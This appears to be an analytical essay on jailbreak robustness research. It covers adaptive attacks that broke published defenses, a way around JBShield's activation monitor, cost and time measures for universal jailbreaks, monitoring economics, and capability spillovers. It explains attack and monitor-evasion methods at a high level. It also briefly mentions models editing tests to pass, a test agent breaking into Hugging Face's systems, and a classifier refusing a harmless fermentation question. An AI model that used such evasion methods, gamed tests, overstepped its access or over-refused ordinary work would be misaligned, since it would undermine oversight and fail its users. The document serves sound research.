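Most published defenses have had much weaker tests. Researchers often try a new defense on a fixed collection of jailbreaks that worked on older models, or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defense. A defense can do well on such a test by recognizing those attacks. The image defenses that researchers broke in 2018 had a similar problem.

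Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks. Some of the defenses added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate filter, and some relied on a secret the attacker was not supposed to know. For each defense, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. They could use gradients, train a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, or run an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes. They also held a contest with more than 500 people.

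The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported success rates near zero. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to interrupt its own harmful representations, failed on every request in a standard set. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. On selected tests, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

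These results show that the defenses can be broken, but give little indication of how much effort that takes. The researchers deliberately assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, and they attacked the filters using the filters' own confidence scores, which a company could keep hidden. Most of the twelve defenses target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks by the user. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will process, such as an email. AI agents now also help design attacks, which makes adaptive testing easier for both attackers and defenders.

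JBShield shows how hard it is to tell whether a repaired defense is any better. It monitors a model's activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a request only if both are high. Its designers tested it against an attack adapted to it and reported a 0 percent success rate for the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) noticed that an attacker needs to suppress only one of the signals. Their attack kept the harmful-content signal below its threshold and succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average.

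They then built a replacement. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the space of activations, and that GCG works by suppressing it. Derya and Sunar measure how closely the activations align with this direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a list s of 15 numbers. They compare s with the lists for ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful, using the Mahalanobis distance

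D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ is the average of the ordinary lists and Σ their covariance matrix. The distance is large when the numbers form an unusual combination, even if each is normal by itself. An attacker now has to suppress refusal while keeping the whole pattern ordinary, and these aims conflict. The best attack the researchers could design with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

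The conflict is a plausible reason to expect the new defense to last longer. But the JBShield paper also reported that its defense had survived an adapted attack, and the defense failed when other people designed a better attack. These results don't include an outside team's attack on the new defense.

### How hard jailbreaking was in 2026

Tests of commercial systems give a more favorable picture, because companies use several layers of defense and keep improving them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the time they needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A publicly known attack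 worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack.

Jailbreak defenses have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says that experts took about 5 hours to break one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies calls the time a rough metric. It depends on the experts' skill, which also changes. AISI attributes the gains mainly to company investment in defenses rather than to more capable models.

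FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. In July 2026, they tested these attacks on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one area.

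The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost of finding one was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, estimates that finding one for either model by this method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

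That figure is a statistical lower bound, and it assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which had broken the published defenses. The test shows that two companies had not stopped cheap, known attacks that their competitors could stop, but not how well the two stronger models would hold up against a determined expert.

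Franco's study helps fill this gap for Claude. It used a language model to write and revise attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if four of the five judges agreed. The two attack methods used on every model had a success rate of 2.7 percent against Claude Fable 5, 5.8 percent against the older Claude Opus 4.8, and 8.2 percent against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The study used a different attacker model on Fable 5.1, so that rate is not exactly comparable with the others. Disguising requests with fixed templates almost never worked on the two models where the study tested it.

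Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, publishes newer figures on how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Hendrycks has advised the company and held equity in it, though he said in 2024 that he would give up the equity. In November 2026, the success rate per attempt with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent for chemical misuse and 2.9 percent for biological misuse. With Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. A persistent attacker can still succeed when the rate per attempt is low. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9 percent chance each time would have even odds of at least one success after about 24 attempts.

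These measures cannot be converted into one another. AISI reports how many hours experts need to find a method that works across many requests, and FAR.AI reports the cost of finding one among fixed attacks. Franco and Gray Swan count individual successes, each of which may need its own attack. The tests also use different requests and judges. Claude Fable 5 could therefore have no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test and still give 620 harmful answers in Franco's, many on subjects that FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation.

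### Open-weight models

Most of these defenses depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer releases the weights, anyone can download the model, remove its refusal training cheaply and run it without classifiers. The developer cannot ban those users or patch copies they already have.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was easy to jailbreak, even without changes to its weights. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One jailbreak was a public one for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort.

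AISI reports early evidence that developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, though it is unclear how precisely this works. Otherwise, safeguards on the best closed models mainly delay misuse until open models catch up. AISI cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, and suggests using that time to prepare society for capabilities that will later be widely available.

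### Robust models or better monitoring

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies need very robust models to prevent catastrophic misuse through an API, the interface through which customers use a model on the company's computers. They assume that non-experts would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon. A company could remove risky biology from its general model and offer a separate biology model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Staff could review the most suspicious 0.1 percent of queries, then ban and report anyone they caught. Even if this caught a skilled attacker's harmful queries only 5 percent of the time, the chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries would be

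1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

The calculation assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker. A universal jailbreak undermines this assumption, because a method that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again. The chance of catching the attacker also depends on the number of queries, and would be only 40 percent if ten good answers were enough.

Supporters of monitoring reply that attackers need practice to find such a method, and that bans prevent this practice. They have a good point, since attackers in most published tests could fail as often as they liked, but attackers can sometimes practice elsewhere. The DeepSeek jailbreak carried over from one model to the next, and FAR.AI's toolkit broke Grok and Gemini without adapting to their responses.

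People who favor work on robustness also point to the cost of human review. If a reviewer earning $5 an hour spent 15 seconds on each query, checking 300 queries a month from one user would cost $6.25, out of a subscription of perhaps $20. Companies therefore need automated screening, and the easier the screening is to fool, the more queries people have to check.

Supporters of monitoring argued that AI would mainly make hacking cheaper, so serious damage would take perhaps 100,000 queries and a company could tolerate some failures. That assumption looks weaker now that frontier models are "performing elite cyberattacks," according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

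Anthropic's results support part of each position. Its final classifier system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, half of what the monitoring plan would send to human reviewers, and it held up against attacks far better than a monitor with a 5 percent catch rate would. A company can therefore get useful protection without making the main model very robust. But Anthropic got this protection by repeatedly attacking its classifiers and fixing them, which is adversarial robustness research applied to the monitor.

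## Does work on robustness also make AI more capable?

Hendrycks and Woodside recommended robustness research partly because they expected it to have few capability spillovers. Whether they were right depends on three questions that people often merge. The first is whether the methods that make a model robust also make it more capable. The second is whether more capable models become robust anyway, which would leave dedicated research with little to add. The third is whether robust products are easier to sell, since extra revenue and earlier deployment could speed up AI development even if the methods didn't make models more capable.

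### Do robustness methods raise capabilities?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Papers on new defenses seldom show how much less, because they report the robust model's accuracy on these pictures without an ordinary model's for comparison. Bunzel worked out the difference for the 186 robust models in VanillaBench, comparing them with the best ordinary classifiers published by the same year and with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For that comparison, Bunzel found an exact match for 90 of the models and used a related architecture for 94 more.

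| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Points lost against same or related architecture | Points lost, exact matches only | Points lost against best model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.8 |

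Only two robust models were more accurate than the ordinary networks they were paired with, each by about 0.4 points, and neither result is good evidence that adversarial training raised accuracy. In one pair, the two networks had related but different architectures. In the other, on ImageNet, the ordinary network was trained with its original recipe, although better recipes now exist.

But robustness research can produce techniques that other people use to raise accuracy. The best-known case is AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains a network on ordinary and adversarial images together, but keeps separate normalization statistics (the averages a network uses to rescale its internal signals) for each. The adversarial images then serve as extra training data without distorting how the network handles ordinary ones, and accuracy on ImageNet goes up. This kind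 of spillover does not appear in VanillaBench, which covers only models built to be robust.

Around 2020, two methods for training language models, FreeLB and ALUM, applied adversarial changes to a model's embeddings instead of to the words. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) cites both methods as examples of training that can improve performance as well as robustness. Chatbots later trained in a similar way became more robust but often less useful. Tamber and colleagues' own search models improved slightly after training on several kinds of attack at once. Average benchmark scores rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for a model that finds relevant passages and from 61.5 to 62.4 for one that reorders them. Hendrycks and Woodside had already conceded that hand-written adversarial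 text seemed to help capabilities, so their claim of few capability spillovers was always weaker for language.

Reward models matter most here, because they are the kind of proxy that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to make robust. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find answers that a target reward model scores too highly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the score from a second reward model, the attacker earns

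R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

T is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, λ is the weight on the second score, and C is large enough that the attacker always does better by getting R₁ above T. The attacker therefore looks for answers that score well with the target and very badly with the second model. Such answers are usually poor. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers with no punctuation, and another to answers that just repeated the prompt. The team added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with a better one, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

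Chatbots trained with the robust reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as chatbots trained with an ordinary one. But in a separate test, which used a larger reward model in place of human judgment to measure quality, the best chatbot improved only slightly. The main benefit was that quality held up as training went on. The method also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

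Tamber and colleagues found a similarly small gain. In comparisons judged by an AI, chatbots trained with a robust reward model won about 46 percent and those trained with an ordinary one won 39 to 43 percent. The rest were ties. One robust reward model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences in held-out data but still produced a better chatbot, so the improvement probably came from the reward model being harder to exploit.

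These results complicate the 2022 argument. A robust proxy helps safety because a developer can optimize against it for longer before the results go wrong, but the same extra training can also produce a better product. The gains so far are small, though they could be larger where exploitation of the proxy limits training. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that models have long cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. If a grader prevented this, models would earn reward mainly by writing working code, which would probably make them better programmers.

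### Do more capable models become robust on their own?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise with capability. Hendrycks was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent check on the 2022 advice. They took 26 chatbots' scores on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. This gives a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis then finds the set of weights v, one per test, for which the models' weighted totals differ most. Model i's capability score is its weighted total,

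cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ.

This single number accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chatbots' test scores. For image classifiers, the researchers used ImageNet accuracy instead. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a more robust model.

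| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.979 |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool earlier language models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and word changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 0.458 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates collected from real use | −0.314 |
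| GCG | Suffixes found with gradients | −0.284 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written and revised by a language model | −0.428 |
| Projected gradient attack | Small changes to ImageNet pictures | −0.418 |

The capability tests have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ImageNet-A and ANLI now measure little besides capability. AdvGLUE also measures mostly capability. The ordinary questions it was built from have a correlation of 0.617, so adding attacks barely changed what the test measures. But more capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks and gradient attacks.

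The negative figures deserve less weight than the positive ones. With 26 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.39 in size to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and among the jailbreak results only TAP's is that large. The gradient-attack result comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, and may just reflect differences in how much accuracy their developers gave up for robustness.

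Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed tests are more likely to correlate with capability than scores against changing attacks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their jailbreaks were also fixed texts, reused on every model. A more likely reason is that ANLI questions have right answers, which a more capable model is more likely to find. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to refuse, and a more capable model may also be better at following the attacker's instructions.

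The same study found a correlation of 0.787 between capability and scores on MT-Bench, which, like the reward-model experiments, uses AI judges to rate chatbots. The judge in those experiments may therefore have preferred chatbots trained with robust reward models for their capability as well as their better behavior.

Evidence from newer models also suggests that capability by itself contributes little to robustness. Davies compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation (R² = 0.097). On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted jailbreaks much better on biological weapons than on chemical ones, which supports AISI's view that companies' targeted investment matters more. Gleave attributes this difference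 to companies having started with biology, where the line between harmful and harmless requests is also clearer. Newer models are not always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, Fable 5, though the attacker models differed.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) gives only weak support for its conclusion that model size does not predict robustness. Among the seven small open models it tested, larger ones tended to be harder to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With so few models, even a correlation that strong is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Size is also a poor measure of capability, and the AI judge may have counted too many answers as harmful, since a preliminary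 check by a non-expert found much lower harm rates.

Image classifiers provide better evidence on the other side. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of them on pictures altered with masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. Attack success fell by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. However, these attacks make preset changes and do not search for a particular network's weaknesses, so they are closer to the hard photographs in ImageNet-A than to an adversary who adapts.

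Capability can also make a successful jailbreak more dangerous. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, as happened with Claude Opus 4. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost 33.1 percent of its performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. So if two models are equally easy to jailbreak, the more capable one gives an attacker more help, because it has more knowledge and loses less of its performance.

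Gleave spent most of a decade of work on adversarial robustness doubting that anyone would solve it. Gleave is now more optimistic, partly because of a new capability, and thinks defenders can have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help over many turns. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces one wrong label, but an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs a model to understand the goal and keep working toward it for thousands of tokens without triggering any of several defenses.

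Reasoning models are harder to attack undetected because they write out their reasoning before they answer. FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak a model, but they find it hard to stop the model from describing the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. Gleave would choose this kind of monitoring if a company could have only one defense. Training the model to reason about whether to refuse would be a close second.

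In this case, capability research produced something defenders can use, but a company still has to build the monitor and test it against attacks. Gleave is also less hopeful about requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. For example, after one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators had to analyze the attack with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help.

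### Does robustness bring AI to market sooner?

Making a self-driving car resistant to doctored road signs does not make it better at reasoning in general. People sometimes argue that robustness would improve these cars' general capabilities, because they are rare for lack of it. Ren and colleagues consider this argument dubious, and being ready for deployment is indeed different from being more capable. But a more robust car may go on sale sooner, and the revenue could pay for more capable systems.

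In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika addressed a related worry, that safety work would create a false perception of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies did not yet have credible safety efforts, and that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. Their reply covers products that only seem safe, but not a defense that works and makes a product worth selling. The check they recommend would also miss the effect of such a defense on sales, because it measures whether a method raises scores such as ImageNet accuracy, and a method can increase sales without changing those scores.

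Robustness work probably has little commercial effect on image classifiers. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss of accuracy in exchange for protection, but that a ten-point loss could make a model unusable. Most robust classifiers are closer to the ten-point loss.

AI agents are a harder case for the 2022 recommendation. An assistant that can open a person's email is risky to use if it is vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attacker could get it to reveal private messages. A reliable defense would make it safer to give agents access to bank accounts or company systems, and more customers would probably pay for them.

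Better safeguards can also win back business that companies lose by refusing harmless requests. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated the question as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model. Companies can accept such a wide safety margin in biology, but they cannot easily do so in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like the ordinary programming work that brings in much of their revenue. A classifier that separates the two more accurately improves security and also increases sales.

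It is less clear how much this speeds up AI development overall. Companies already sell chatbots and agents even though experts can break them. For example, Grok and Gemini were on sale while FAR.AI could jailbreak them cheaply. Better defenses would therefore mainly speed up uses where one successful attack is very damaging, and such uses will become more common as agents take on more responsibility. But if robustness is profitable, companies have their own reasons to fund it, so an additional safety researcher may bring deployment forward only a little.
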